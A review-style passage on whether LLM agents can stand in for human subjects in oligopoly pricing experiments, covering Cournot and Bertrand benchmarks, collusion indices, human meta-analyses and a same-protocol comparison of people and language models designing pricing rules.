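# Can LLM Agents Stand In for Human Subjects in Oligopoly Experiments?

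## Oligopoly games, measures of collusion and what standing in would require

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's choice of price or output changes what the others earn. For more than half a century, economists have studied such markets in laboratory experiments where volunteers play the firms and are paid according to the profits they make. Since 2023, researchers have also run these experiments with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, in place of the volunteers. In this work, an LLM agent is a language model that a program prompts each round with the rules and the history of play, and that returns a decision, usually a price or a quantity. Such agents are cheap and quick to run, but it is harder to determine whether their behaviour predicts what people would have done. The answer depends partly on the game and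 on how the researcher scores it.

### Choosing quantities and choosing prices

In a Cournot game, firms choose quantities at the same time and total output sets the price. Suppose two firms each pay 1 to make a unit, and the price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is total output. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, firm 1 earns (99 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, which is highest at q₁ = (99 − q₂)/2. Each firm's output is the best response to the other's only when both make 33 units. Total output is then 66, the price is 34 and each firm earns 1,089. This outcome is the Nash benchmark for a single round.

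In the joint-profit benchmark, a monopolist who owned both firms would make 49.5 units in total, sell them at 50.5 and earn about 2,450, compared with the 2,178 that the two rivals earn between them. This outcome is hard to sustain because each firm can earn more by producing more. If firm 2 sticks to its half, 24.75 units, firm 1 does best by making about 37, which raises its profit from 1,225 to 1,378. In the Walrasian outcome, at the other extreme, firms expand until the price falls to cost, so total output is 99 and neither firm earns a profit. Firms can end up there if each one tries to beat its rivals instead of maximizing its own profit.

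In a Bertrand game, firms choose prices and buyers respond. If the products are identical, every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, and sellers who tie split the demand. When two firms with equal costs charge the same price above cost, either can nearly double its sales by charging a cent less. The Nash benchmark is therefore a price equal to cost, even with only two firms. Experiments often restrict prices to whole numbers, which leaves sellers a small profit even at the competitive price. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, let sellers with no costs charge any whole number from 2 to 10, and the competitive price is 2.

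Most real products differ somewhat, and a seller who charges slightly more than a rival keeps some customers. Logit demand is a standard way to model this. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use it in the following form, apart from a factor that only changes the currency unit:

qᵢ = β · exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [Σⱼ exp((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here qᵢ is what firm i sells at price pᵢ, aᵢ is the quality of its product, and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different buyers find the products; as it approaches zero, the game approaches the one with identical products. The parameter β sets the size of the market. Fish and colleagues take most of their values from an earlier study of self-learning pricing software (aᵢ = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25, unit cost 1). They chose β = 100 because sales of 80.4 units seemed more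 natural for a language model to read than sales of 0.804. With two firms and these values, each firm earns roughly 22 at the Nash price of about 1.47 and 34 at the joint-profit price of about 1.92. Many experiments with people use linear demand instead, in which a firm's sales fall with its own price and rise with the average price of its rivals.

In a Cournot game, the best reply to a rival's output cut is to expand, which offsets part of the cut, whereas in a Bertrand game with differentiated products, the best reply to a rival's price increase is to raise one's own price. Suetens and Potters (2007), in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, offer this difference as one possible reason why people collude more when they set prices than when they set quantities.

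### Why repetition can hold prices up

The analysis so far covers a single round, but firms usually compete repeatedly. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), explains how repetition can sustain collusion. Suppose two sellers of an identical product split the joint profit π equally each round. A seller who undercuts the other takes nearly all of π once, then earns nothing if the rival responds by pricing at cost forever. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on next round's profit relative to this round's. Colluding is then worth π/2 × (1 + δ + δ² + …), or (π/2)/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth nearly π. Colluding is therefore more profitable whenever δ is at least 1/2. With n firms, each share falls to π/n and the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, which is two-thirds for three firms and three-quarters for four.

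Laboratory experiments use the continuation probability, the known chance that the game goes on for another round, as δ. A supergame is one complete repeated game against the same opponents.

The threat in this argument is a grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until somebody defects and never cooperates again. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. The player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move, so a rival who cuts its price can restore cooperation by returning to the high price. Both strategies work only if players value future profits enough, and how much is enough depends on the game. For a grim trigger, the minimum weight on next round's profit relative to this round's is the one-round gain from cheating divided by the gap between the cheat's profit and the Nash profit. In the Cournot example that is (1,378 − 1,225)/(1,378 − 1,089), or 0.53. In the logit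 market above it is about 0.39, because a price cut wins over only some of the rival's customers.

Theory does not reliably predict whether players will collude in these games, and experiments are one way to find out. If everyone knows which round is the last, cheating in that round can't be punished later, so it is the best reply. Players then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so cheating is the best reply there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People often cooperate in such games anyway. If nobody knows which round is the last, the competitive price, the price that maximizes joint profit and many prices between them can all be equilibria. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not predict which of these prices an industry will reach.

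Economists call collusion tacit when firms sustain prices above the Nash benchmark without communication or agreement, and explicit when they do so by communicating or agreeing. "Supracompetitive" is a more cautious term because it covers any outcome above the Nash benchmark, whatever the cause. For example, a seller may charge too much because it has not noticed that a lower price would be more profitable.

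### Scoring an outcome

To compare markets with different costs and demand, researchers convert each outcome to a collusion index:

index = (observed − Nash) / (joint profit − Nash)

A market at the Nash benchmark scores 0, a fully collusive one scores 1, and one more competitive than Nash scores below 0. The index can be calculated from price, quantity or profit, and the choice can change the score. Suppose the two Cournot firms produce 60 units in total. The price is then 40, which is 6 above the Nash price of 34. The fully collusive price, 50.5, is 16.5 above the Nash price, so the index is 0.36 on price. It is also 0.36 on quantity. Total profit is 2,340, which is 162 above the Nash level, and the joint-profit maximum is 272 above that level, so the index is 0.60 on profit.

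| Outcome | Total output | Price | Total profit | Index on price or quantity | Index on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price equals cost | 99 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| Nash benchmark | 66 | 34 | 2,178 | 0 | 0 |
| Observed market | 60 | 40 | 2,340 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Joint-profit benchmark | 49.5 | 50.5 | 2,450 | 1 | 1 |

The profit index is higher than the price index because profit flattens out near its maximum, so the first price increases above Nash bring most of the gain. With identical products, linear demand and the same constant unit cost for every firm, a price index of x corresponds to a profit index of 2x − x². Other demand curves give a different conversion. A study of people that reports 0.36 on price and a study of LLM agents that reports 0.60 on profit may therefore have found nearly the same prices.

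Gaps in published data are at least as large. Suetens and Potters computed both versions for experiments that Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel published in 1963. In two-firm Cournot markets where sellers knew little about each other, the average was −0.12 on price and −0.53 on profit. In the matching three-firm Bertrand markets, the sign changed, from 0.09 on price to −0.25 on profit. For the Cournot markets, the conversion formula turns −0.12 into only −0.25. Most of the remaining gap to −0.53 probably comes from variation between rounds and markets, because on a curve of this shape swings in output lower average profit.

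Some researchers also use a different outcome as the zero point of their collusion measure. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) scored the same two-firm markets at −0.10 with the Nash outcome as zero and at 0.63 with the Walrasian outcome as zero. A reader who saw only the second score could mistake markets slightly more competitive than Nash for strongly collusive ones.

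### How a language model becomes a subject

In the experiment by Hanaki and Masiliūnas, people in a French university laboratory read neutrally worded instructions and looked up profits in a table or a calculator. They had 30 seconds for each decision and played 20 rounds with the same partners. The session, which included other games, took about 75 minutes and paid 14.20 euros on average, depending on randomly drawn rounds.

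An LLM agent gets all of this as text. Researchers often put the goal and the rules in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else. In the 300-round market that Fish and colleagues describe, each seller's model receives in every round a goal (to maximise the user's profit in the long run), its unit cost and advice against pricing above a certain ceiling. It also receives all sellers' prices, and its own sales and profits, for the last 100 rounds. The prompt omits the demand function and the fact that the rival is a machine. The model must explain its reasoning, write down "plans and insights" for later and set a price.

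Those notes matter because each call to the model is a separate computation, and nothing carries over between rounds unless the researcher includes it in the next prompt. The agent's memory is therefore part of the experimental design. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, found that a memory of three to five previous messages may be enough to reproduce human behaviour in some laboratory markets.

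A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program samples from those probabilities. When the temperature setting is near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely continuation, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. Two sellers that run on the same model with the same prompt can therefore behave differently, and so can two runs of the same market. This randomness is distinct from the variation between human volunteers.

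Cash payments give human subjects a reason to pursue the firm's profit despite boredom, concern for fairness or the wish to beat a neighbour. An LLM agent isn't paid, so the sentence that states its goal has to provide that reason, which makes the wording part of the treatment. The rest of the set-up matters too. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), prices range from near the monopoly level down to Nash depending on how the researchers configure the agents.

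### The proposal to simulate people

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, made the best-known case for replacing human subjects with language models, at least at the start of a project. They propose *Homo silicus* as a companion to *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person who always optimises. Language models learn from many records of people buying, bargaining and complaining about prices, and from most of published social science. Developers then train them to respond much as a person would. A researcher can give such an agent information, money and preferences and see what it chooses.

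The most obvious reasons to use LLM agents in place of people are cost and speed. The experiments in the paper ran in minutes for a trivial sum. LLM agents also widen the range of experiments researchers can run. A well-known survey from 1986 asked people whether a shop acts unfairly when it raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. Horton and colleagues put the question to agents with six political outlooks and added rises to $16, $40 and $100. In another simulation, they showed the same agent every version of a question, which would reveal the study's purpose to a human volunteer but not to a model that doesn't remember the earlier versions. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, adds that researchers can run experiments that would be unethical with people and can control whom the subjects are supposed to represent.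 *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to find faults in a study's design before anyone runs it.

Horton and colleagues write that their simulation results still need confirmation with human data, and their own tests show why. In simple games about dividing money, models without any assigned character chose quite differently from the original human subjects, even though the original paper was almost certainly in the training data. The fit improved when the researchers mixed selfish, fair-minded and efficiency-minded agents, using the human choices to set the proportions. On a new set of games, this mixture roughly halved the squared error, from 0.182 to 0.094.

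Liang's worry is about new experiments. A formal theory's assumptions limit what it can predict in an untried situation, whereas a language model's answers in one task need not constrain its answers in the next. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) therefore accept simulation as a way to choose which study to run, but reject it as a substitute for the study unless the researcher also collects some human responses and uses them to correct the simulated ones. They also cite a review of 53 comparisons between models and people, only one of which tested the models on scenarios that were new to them. The classic oligopoly games and their results have been in print for decades, so models may have seen them in training.

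### Four tests of standing in

"The model behaves like people" can mean several things, and a study that establishes one of them may provide no evidence about the others. Four tests cover most of what researchers mean, and each requires a closer resemblance than the one before.

The least demanding test compares average levels. LLM agents pass if they reach the same average price, quantity or profit as people in the same game, measured on the same index. They can pass by luck. Two copies of a program that made 30 units every round, whatever happened, would match two human firms whose combined output averaged 60.

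A more demanding requirement is that agents match treatment effects, the changes in behaviour that follow when the experimenter changes one feature, such as adding a third firm or letting sellers talk. The agents should move in the same direction as people and by a similar amount, and they should not respond to changes that have no effect on people. Hullman and colleagues report a comparison across 156 published experiments in psychology and management in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had been absent in people, and on average they exaggerated the size of effects. An agent may also match a treatment effect without matching the price level, if it responds correctly to a third firm but charges too much throughout. Such an agent would still be useful for many questions about competition policy.

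It is harder to show that people and LLMs use the same strategies, because a record of prices shows only what happened. If two sellers keep their prices high for 50 rounds, the record doesn't show how either would have responded to a price cut. Hillenbrand and colleagues address this by having people specify their full strategy in advance. Each participant chooses a starting price, a rule for the round after winning the sale, a rule for the round after losing it, and instructions for prices that would leave the permitted range. These choices allow 67,068 distinct strategies, including tit-for-tat and constant undercutting. The researchers then gave LLMs the same task. This is a same-protocol comparison, in which people and LLM agents receive the same game, information and instructions as nearly as possible.

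The hardest requirement is that language models reproduce the spread of human behaviour, both between individuals and between markets. Return to the Cournot example and suppose that half the markets collude fully, at 49.5 units, while the other half compete hard, at 70.5. Average output is 60 and the average index on quantity is 0.36, the same as if every market had produced 60. But the average index on profit is 0.19, compared with 0.60 when all the markets are alike. A competition authority would care about the difference too, since it would face a cartel in half the markets rather than a mild problem in all of them. Language models tend to reproduce this spread badly. Liang reports that their answers vary far less than people's and usually cluster around a single peak where human answers form several. She traces part of the difficulty to the unsettled question of whether a model represents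 one typical person, a whole population or a collection of characters that the prompt calls up.

### Predicting people and predicting AI agents

These tests treat human behaviour as the target, but much of the research on LLM agents in markets aims to understand the agents themselves. Horton and colleagues say in a footnote that they want tools for understanding humans and are not studying the behaviour of language models for its own sake. Fish and colleagues cite that programme in a footnote and distinguish their work from it. They treat AI agents as "a completely new kind of economic agent" because firms have begun to hand pricing decisions to such systems. *BehaviorBench* (2026) calls the field "inherently bidirectional" for this reason, and *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) argues for studying the conduct of AI agents in its own right.

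The same experiment can be used to study human behaviour or deployed pricing agents, but it counts as evidence for different things. If LLM sellers hold prices far above the human level, they have failed as stand-ins for people, but the result is important for understanding what happens when shops delegate pricing to them. Prompt sensitivity and memorised textbook results both make it harder to draw conclusions about people. In a study of deployed systems, prompt sensitivity is part of the finding, provided the prompts resemble those that firms actually use, and memorisation matters because it will also affect how agents price in real markets. A measurement of one model may not apply to its successor, whereas a good measurement of human behaviour may hold for decades.

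## What people do in oligopoly experiments

People who play an oligopoly game without talking to each other usually end up near the Nash benchmark. Pairs of sellers sometimes end up above it, groups of four rarely do, and markets with identical rules can produce very different results. Economists have tested hundreds of versions of these games, so there is a large human record to compare LLM agents with, although it has more gaps than its size suggests.

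### How much people collude on average

In *How Much Collusion?*, Engel (2007) pooled half a century of oligopoly experiments. More than 100 of some 150 papers reported enough data for him to calculate an index of collusion, and these covered about 500 experimental settings. *Tacit Collusion* (Engel 2015) repeated the analysis with 140 papers and 657 settings.

In one of the markets that Fouraker and Siegel described in 1963, three students chose quantities, and the Walrasian output was 60 units, the Nash output 45 and the joint-profit output 30. Eleven such groups produced 48.1 units on average in the second-to-last round. Engel's 2015 paper uses a scale that runs from 0% at the Walrasian outcome to 100% at the joint-profit benchmark. These groups score (60 − 48.1)/(60 − 30), or 40%, on that scale. On the collusion index, which starts from the Nash output instead, they score (45 − 48.1)/(45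 − 30), or −0.21. Engel prefers the Walrasian scale for antitrust purposes because firms that play Nash in a Cournot game already charge more than the competitive price.

The average on the Walrasian scale is about 49%, and individual settings range from −96% to 136%. The Nash outcome's score on this scale depends on the game. In a Cournot game with identical products, linear demand and constant costs, it is 2/(n + 1) for n firms, which is 67% for two firms, 50% for three and 40% for four. In a Bertrand game with identical products, it is 0%. The overall average is therefore weak evidence on whether people do better or worse than Nash.

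In *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, Fiala and Suetens (2017) collected 50 treatments, from 18 published studies, in which at least three sellers faced the same rivals throughout and could not communicate. They measured collusion with an index that equals zero at the Nash equilibrium. The average was −0.15, so these sellers competed slightly harder than in the Nash equilibrium. Across treatments, the index ranged from −2.40 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.50. About three-quarters of the treatments had the strategic structure of a Cournot game, and more price-setting markets would probably have raised the average.

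### Which features of a market matter

Engel estimates the effect of each design feature twice. The lenient calculation treats every setting as separate evidence, while the strict one allows for the likely similarity between settings from the same paper. Some large effects hold under both calculations. Collusion rises from 48% to 96% when sellers promise to match any lower price, since a rival then gains little by undercutting them. It is 19 percentage points higher when products are imperfect substitutes than when they are identical, although some of that gap would appear even if everyone played Nash, because the Nash price of a differentiated product is above cost. Collusion is 21 points lower when a group, rather than an individual, makes each firm's decisions.

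Other effects hold only under the lenient calculation. Sellers who choose quantities score 8 points lower than sellers who choose prices, even though theory predicts the opposite on the Walrasian scale, where the Nash outcome is well above 0% in a Cournot game and, with identical products, at 0% in a Bertrand game. In Fiala and Suetens's sample of larger markets, price-setting games and others with the same structure score 0.37 to 0.46 higher on the collusion index. Fixed costs seem to raise collusion by 11 points, though they should not affect the optimal price in the short run. Differences between the firms have almost no effect, although antitrust guidelines treat them as an obstacle to collusion.

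The description of the game also affects how much people cooperate. Engel left out most experiments that present the game as payoffs with no mention of a market. In an earlier experiment, he and a co-author had found that people cooperate significantly less once they learn that they are competing in a market. An LLM agent whose prompt uses the word "firm" should be compared with people whose instructions also use it.

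### Two, three and four firms

The best-documented treatment effect is the number effect, the fall in tacit collusion as the number of firms rises. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001; journal version 2004) reviews earlier Cournot experiments and reports new ones with two to five firms under the same rules. Pairs colluded to some extent, and groups of three produced about the Nash output. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced the Nash output or more.

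*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combines a meta-analysis with two new experiments on 368 participants. It finds that collusion falls from two firms to three and again from three to four, whether sellers set prices or quantities and whether or not the firms are alike. The evidence for the drop from three to four is weaker. Horstmann's earlier doctoral thesis, *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (2016), concluded from a meta-analysis and two experiments that markets with three and four firms are equally competitive. Fiala and Suetens also found no significant effect of group size among markets with three or more sellers.

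In Engel's data, average collusion on the Walrasian scale is 56% with two firms, 44% with three and 30% with four. Under his strict calculation, the fall from two to four firms is significant, but the fall from two to three is not. The Walrasian scale also exaggerates the effect of adding firms in Cournot games. The Nash outcome on that scale falls from 67% with two firms to 50% with three and 40% with four, so measured collusion would decline somewhat even if players never tried to collude.

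Bertrand markets with identical products avoid this problem, because the Nash price equals cost however many sellers there are. Hanaki and Masiliūnas list Dufwenberg and Gneezy's (2000) experiment on such markets among several in which two price-setting sellers competed less fiercely and earned more than three or four did. Since the single-round prediction is the same for every group size, the difference has to come from something it leaves out, such as repetition, the difficulty of coordinating or error.

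### Numbers or incentives?

Hanaki and Masiliūnas asked whether the number of firms itself causes the effect, since adding firms to an ordinary Cournot game also changes the incentives. In their version, with two firms, the gain from colluding was 0.89 times the extra gain from cheating, and with four it was 0.64 times. The Nash output per firm also fell from 26.7 to 16, while the permitted range stayed at 0 to 50. With four firms, players therefore have much more room to err above the Nash output than below it, so careless choices make a market look competitive.

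They estimate the effect of noise with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players choose better options more often but still make mistakes. At a noise level close to the one that best fits their data, the model predicts an average output per firm of 26.8 with two firms and 20.6 with four. People produced about 27.2 and 20.8. Noise can therefore explain nearly all of the difference in output between the two markets, without any difference in people's ability to collude.

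The researchers then built markets in which each firm's profit depends on the average output of its rivals instead of their total. The collusive, Nash and Walrasian outputs stayed at 10, 16 and 20 per firm whatever the number of firms, and the profits at each output did not change either. The number of firms no longer affected average behaviour, and the collusion index was 0.05 with two firms, 0.02 with three and 0.00 with four. How the screen displayed output mattered more than the number of rivals. Half of the participants saw a scale on which higher numbers meant lower output, and their collusion index was 0.24 higher, largely because people like to pick 10.

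These markets are artificial, since in the two-firm version an extra unit from the rival lowers a firm's price three times as much as an extra unit of its own. A real merger also changes incentives and the number of firms together, so the ordinary number effect is still the right target for a study of mergers. But the result affects how to interpret a match between LLM agents and people. An LLM agent that makes few random errors might show no number effect in a Cournot game even if it colluded as readily as people do, and one that makes many might show the effect without any strategic sense.

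### What sellers know about their rivals

In experiments, only some kinds of information about rivals seem to help collusion, although textbook theory suggests that such information helps by making cheating easier to spot. When sellers could see each rival's profit, the average collusion index in Fiala and Suetens's sample was −0.53, compared with 0.00 when they could not. After adjusting for other features of the experiments, Fiala and Suetens estimated a reduction of between 0.4 and 0.8, which remained when they dropped every study designed to test the effect of information. Information about rivals' combined choices seemed to raise the index by 0.3 to 0.4, but this result did not hold when they dropped those studies.

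Imitation is the most likely reason why profit information hurts. In the Cournot example from the previous section, each firm makes 33 units and earns 1,089 at the Nash benchmark. If firm 2 expands to 40, the price falls to 27, and firm 2 earns 1,040 while firm 1 earns 858. Firm 2 now earns less than before but more than firm 1. If firm 1 copies it and also produces 40, both earn 760. Whenever the price is above cost, the biggest producer earns the most, so copying the most successful seller pushes the market towards the Walrasian outcome.

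Fiala and Suetens also report that profit information has no significant effect in the first round, which would fit an effect that develops as people learn. This is weak evidence for the oligopoly games, because the first-round estimate (−0.48) is as large as some of the later ones and is insignificant only because it is imprecise.

### The first 50 rounds and the next thousand

Until recently, economists considered 50 rounds a long experiment. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2013), Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran 1,200 rounds in less than two hours by cutting each one to four seconds. The 72 students played Cournot games in pairs or threes and changed rivals after every 400 rounds. The researchers didn't tell them how profits depended on quantities, but after each round a graph showed what everyone in the market had produced and earned.

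For the first 50 rounds, the students behaved like those in earlier experiments and drifted towards the Walrasian outcome. Output then fell past the Nash level without levelling off and, in the two-firm markets, came close to the joint-profit benchmark. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015), a comment on the original paper, repeated the experiment with linear demand and in markets of two or four firms that never changed rivals. The average outputs in the two studies, converted to the collusion index, are as follows.

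| Rounds | Two firms (Friedman) | Two firms (Oechssler) | Three firms (Friedman) | Four firms (Oechssler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.16 | −1.25 |
| 1–400 | 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.05 | −0.78 |
| 401–800 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.03 | −0.40 |
| 801–1,200 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.26 | −0.33 |

A researcher who stopped after 50 rounds would have concluded that pairs of sellers don't collude in this game. Markets with four firms also become less competitive over time, but the trend flattens after about 600 rounds and average output stays above the Nash level.

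Friedman and colleagues traced the turn to a change in how people react to each other. In the first 50 rounds, a seller in a two-firm market typically closed more than half the gap when its rival produced more, and hardly responded when its rival produced less. By the last 50 rounds this difference had mostly gone, and sellers moved about a third of the way towards their rival's output whether it was higher or lower. Such matching works much like tit-for-tat. Between the first block of 400 rounds and the last, the average spell of collusion in two-firm markets grew from 24 rounds to 174, and the average time to recover from a breakdown fell from 68 rounds to 14.

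The students did this without understanding the game. In a paid quiz at the end, all twelve participants from two-firm markets who took it knew that expanding output is profitable when both sellers are restricting it, but none knew that expanding beyond the Nash output loses money when the rival is producing the Nash output. An LLM agent might instead reach the same prices by deriving the Nash benchmark from a textbook formula.

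The number of rounds seems to matter more than the time people have to think. Fifty rounds took a little over three minutes here and more than an hour in earlier studies, but the results were much the same. Human and LLM markets should therefore be compared at the same round. Most of the human data don't allow this beyond about the first hundred rounds. The treatments that Fiala and Suetens collected averaged 43 rounds and none went past 120, while Fish and colleagues ran their LLM sellers for 300.

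Engel finds no overall relation between an experiment's length and the amount of collusion. His data can't establish whether length matters, because he had to average each setting over all its rounds and because Friedman and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment on this subject as long as theirs. Engel also finds no clear effect of experience from previous experiments.

### New rivals and last rounds

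Most experiments on collusion keep the same sellers together from round to round. A seller who meets new rivals every round can't punish a price cut or reward restraint, and Hanaki and Masiliūnas rejected random rematching because it would make collusion very difficult to study. Students in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues changed rivals only twice. Those who had been colluding began cautiously with their new rivals and gradually returned to low output. In the two-firm markets, they reached low output faster than they had the first time.

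Collusion also tended to break down just before the end of a block. In theory, a known last round should keep collusion from ever starting, but people acted on that logic only in the last few of hundreds of rounds.

### Identical markets that end up far apart

Average output in the two-firm markets run by Oechssler and colleagues settled at about 29 units per firm, between the Nash output of 33 and the collusive output of 24.75, but hardly any individual market stayed there. Three of the six pairs sustained full collusion and the other three settled near Nash. The four-firm markets also split, with three hovering near the Walrasian outcome and three reaching the Nash level at least part of the time. This clustering is more surprising because the players had no way to calculate any of these outcomes.

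Median output in the original experiment shows a similar pattern. In the last 400 rounds, the median in the two-firm markets corresponds to a collusion index of 0.94, while the mean gives 0.57. Most pairs colluded almost fully, but a minority produced enough to lower the index based on the mean substantially.

Outcomes vary so much that a single human average is an imprecise benchmark for LLM agents. The treatments in Fiala and Suetens's sample contain fewer than eight independent markets on average. If half of all pairs collude in a game, a sample of eight pairs could easily include as few as two colluding pairs or as many as six.

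### Limits of the human benchmark

Nearly all of these sellers were students playing for small sums. Participants earned about $21 in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues and about 18 euros in the replication. Engel notes that in related games, larger stakes usually don't change the qualitative results. He also finds that managers of real firms collude 21 points more than students, but this effect holds only under his lenient calculation. Groups collude less than individuals by a similar amount, and real firms mostly decide in groups, so it is unclear whether student data overstate or understate collusion among real firms.

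Laboratory experiments also leave out many features of real markets. A computer usually plays the buyers, and collusion is 22 points lower when people play them instead. No authority fines sellers who collude. Davies and Olczak (2008) point out that tacit collusion in experiments appears mainly between two fairly similar firms, whereas prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of considerably different sizes. The members of those cartels could talk to each other, and experiments that allow communication produce much more collusion than the ones described here.

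### Regularities that a stand-in should reproduce

The sizes below are on the collusion index, except those the table gives in percentage points, which are on the Walrasian scale. They are rough, and a researcher who has human data from the exact game should use that data instead.

| Feature of the market | What people do | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms choosing quantities, short game | Stay close to Nash | About −0.1 in some studies, a little above 0 in others |
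| Three or more firms, short game | Compete slightly harder than Nash | −0.15 on average |
| Four firms instead of two | Collude less | 26 points; 0.7 in one Cournot experiment |
| Prices instead of quantities | Collude more | 8 points; about 0.4 with three or more firms |
| Rivals' individual profits visible | Collude less | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 1,200 rounds, two firms | Move from competition to collusion | From about −0.5 to about 0.5 |
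| 1,200 rounds, four firms | Compete less but stay below Nash | From −1.25 to −0.33 |
| Known last round | Stop colluding just before it | The last few rounds |
| Identical two-firm markets, long game | Split between full collusion and Nash | Three of six pairs each way |

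## Language models given the same pricing task as people

Most researchers who run markets with LLM agents compare the results with theory or with human data from a different game. If the agents charge more than people did, the gap could come from the players or from differences in the games' rules, information or length. Giving people and agents the same protocol removes most of that doubt, but few oligopoly studies do this. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) surveys fifteen studies of LLM agents and people in strategic games. The only oligopoly study among them, by Fish and colleagues, had no human participants. The most direct comparison in which sellers can't communicate is by Hillenbrand and colleagues, who had 966 people and three language models design pricing rules for the same market.

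### A market run by pricing rules

Two sellers with no costs compete for 50 periods at whole-number prices from 2 to 10. In each period, the seller with the lower price sells one unit and earns that price, while the other earns nothing. A coin flip settles ties. Both sellers choose a starting price and then take turns, so in each period one seller can change its price while the other's stays fixed.

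Before each 50-period supergame, the players commit to a full strategy on a dashboard that imitates the repricing software many Amazon sellers use. After a sale or a lost sale, a rule can keep the current price, set a fixed one, or set a price relative to the seller's own last price or the rival's. A program then plays out all 50 periods, and the players see the results and can revise their rules before the next supergame. The same two sellers meet for five supergames, so a market produces 250 periods of prices from only five decisions by each player.

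The Nash price is 2 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 10, so the collusion index is (price − 2)/8, where price is the lower of the two sellers' prices. An index based on profit gives the same value, because the sellers always sell one unit between them and have no costs.

Committing to a rule changes what theory predicts, because sellers can't treat the last period differently from the others and so can't use the usual backward reasoning from a known last round. Hillenbrand and colleagues calculated the expected profits for every pairing of rules and found that any price from 2 to 10 can be a Nash equilibrium. Sellers can sustain a price above 2 with a rule that keeps the current price after a sale and matches the rival's price after a lost one. The researchers class this rule as a form of tit-for-tat.

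Suppose both sellers start at 10. If both use this form of tit-for-tat, the price stays at 10. If each always undercuts the other by 1, the price reaches 2 in the ninth period and averages 2.72, an index of 0.09. If one seller undercuts and the other uses tit-for-tat, the second follows the first down. The average is then about 3.4, an index of 0.17, so one undercutter is enough to remove most of the gain from cooperation.

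### What people charged

The human subjects took part online in December 2025. They had to pass comprehension questions. They had ten minutes to design their first rule and five minutes for each revision. Each received £4 plus £1.50 per point of average profit in one randomly chosen supergame, for an average total of £7.08.

Each of the 483 pairs saw one of six versions of the dashboard. In the baseline, players built a rule without help. A second version added a neutral chatbot built on the language model Llama 3.3. A third displayed a warning that aggressive price-cutting can start a race to the bottom, with tips such as starting near the maximum price. A fourth combined the warning with a chatbot that steered players towards high prices. The last two paired the warning with ready-made rules. One offered a menu of three: undercut the rival, match the rival, or undercut until the price reaches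 the floor and then jump back to 10. The other offered a single button for tit-for-tat with a starting price of 10, with an explanation that both sellers would earn high profits if both chose it.

| Version of the dashboard | Pairs | Average price | Collusion index | Share of rules that were tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88 | 3.43 | 0.18 | 8.1% |
| Neutral chatbot | 71 | 3.52 | 0.19 | 6.5% |
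| Warning | 82 | 4.13 | 0.27 | 12.4% |
| Warning and chatbot | 78 | 4.15 | 0.27 | 6.5% |
| Warning and menu of rules | 82 | 4.26 | 0.28 | 23.3% |
| Warning and one-click tit-for-tat | 82 | 5.28 | 0.41 | 40.0% |

The neutral chatbot had no detectable effect on prices. All four versions with the warning raised prices significantly, largely through their effect on the starting price. Once Hillenbrand and colleagues controlled for the starting price, none of the differences from the baseline remained significant. High starting prices had the most effect when neither seller's rule was aggressive, as in the example above. Prices showed no trend across the five supergames.

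The baseline score of 0.18 is weak evidence of tacit collusion because the Nash price is also the lowest price the game allows, so mistakes can only raise the market price above it. Two sellers who each picked a price at random and never changed it would average 4.52, an index of 0.31, which is higher than people reached in five of the six versions. Many of the rules were far from optimal. In the first supergame with the neutral chatbot, players who did not consult it earned on average about half of what the best possible rule would have earned against the same rival.

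The rules are more informative than the prices. In the baseline, about 35% of them undercut the rival or the seller's own last price, and another 21% made some concession after winning a sale. If players chose independently, two tit-for-tat sellers would meet in fewer than 1 in 100 baseline markets, and in only about 1 in 6 markets even with the one-click button.

### What the language models charged

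Hillenbrand and colleagues then gave the baseline task to three open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, and two larger models from February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. They ran Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 with and without reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers, making five configurations in total. Each configuration had 50 pairs of sellers, and both sellers in a pair used the same model and settings.

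The models' instructions closely followed the human ones and kept the payment in pounds. After each supergame, the models received the same kind of feedback as people, and their earlier decisions stayed in the conversation. The researchers removed references to the screen, the time limits and a tool that let people preview how their rule would react. They also told the models to maximise profit and to explain their reasoning before submitting a rule. People received neither instruction, and the second could matter because writing a justification may encourage a more deliberate choice. The comparison is still much closer than one between studies that use different games.

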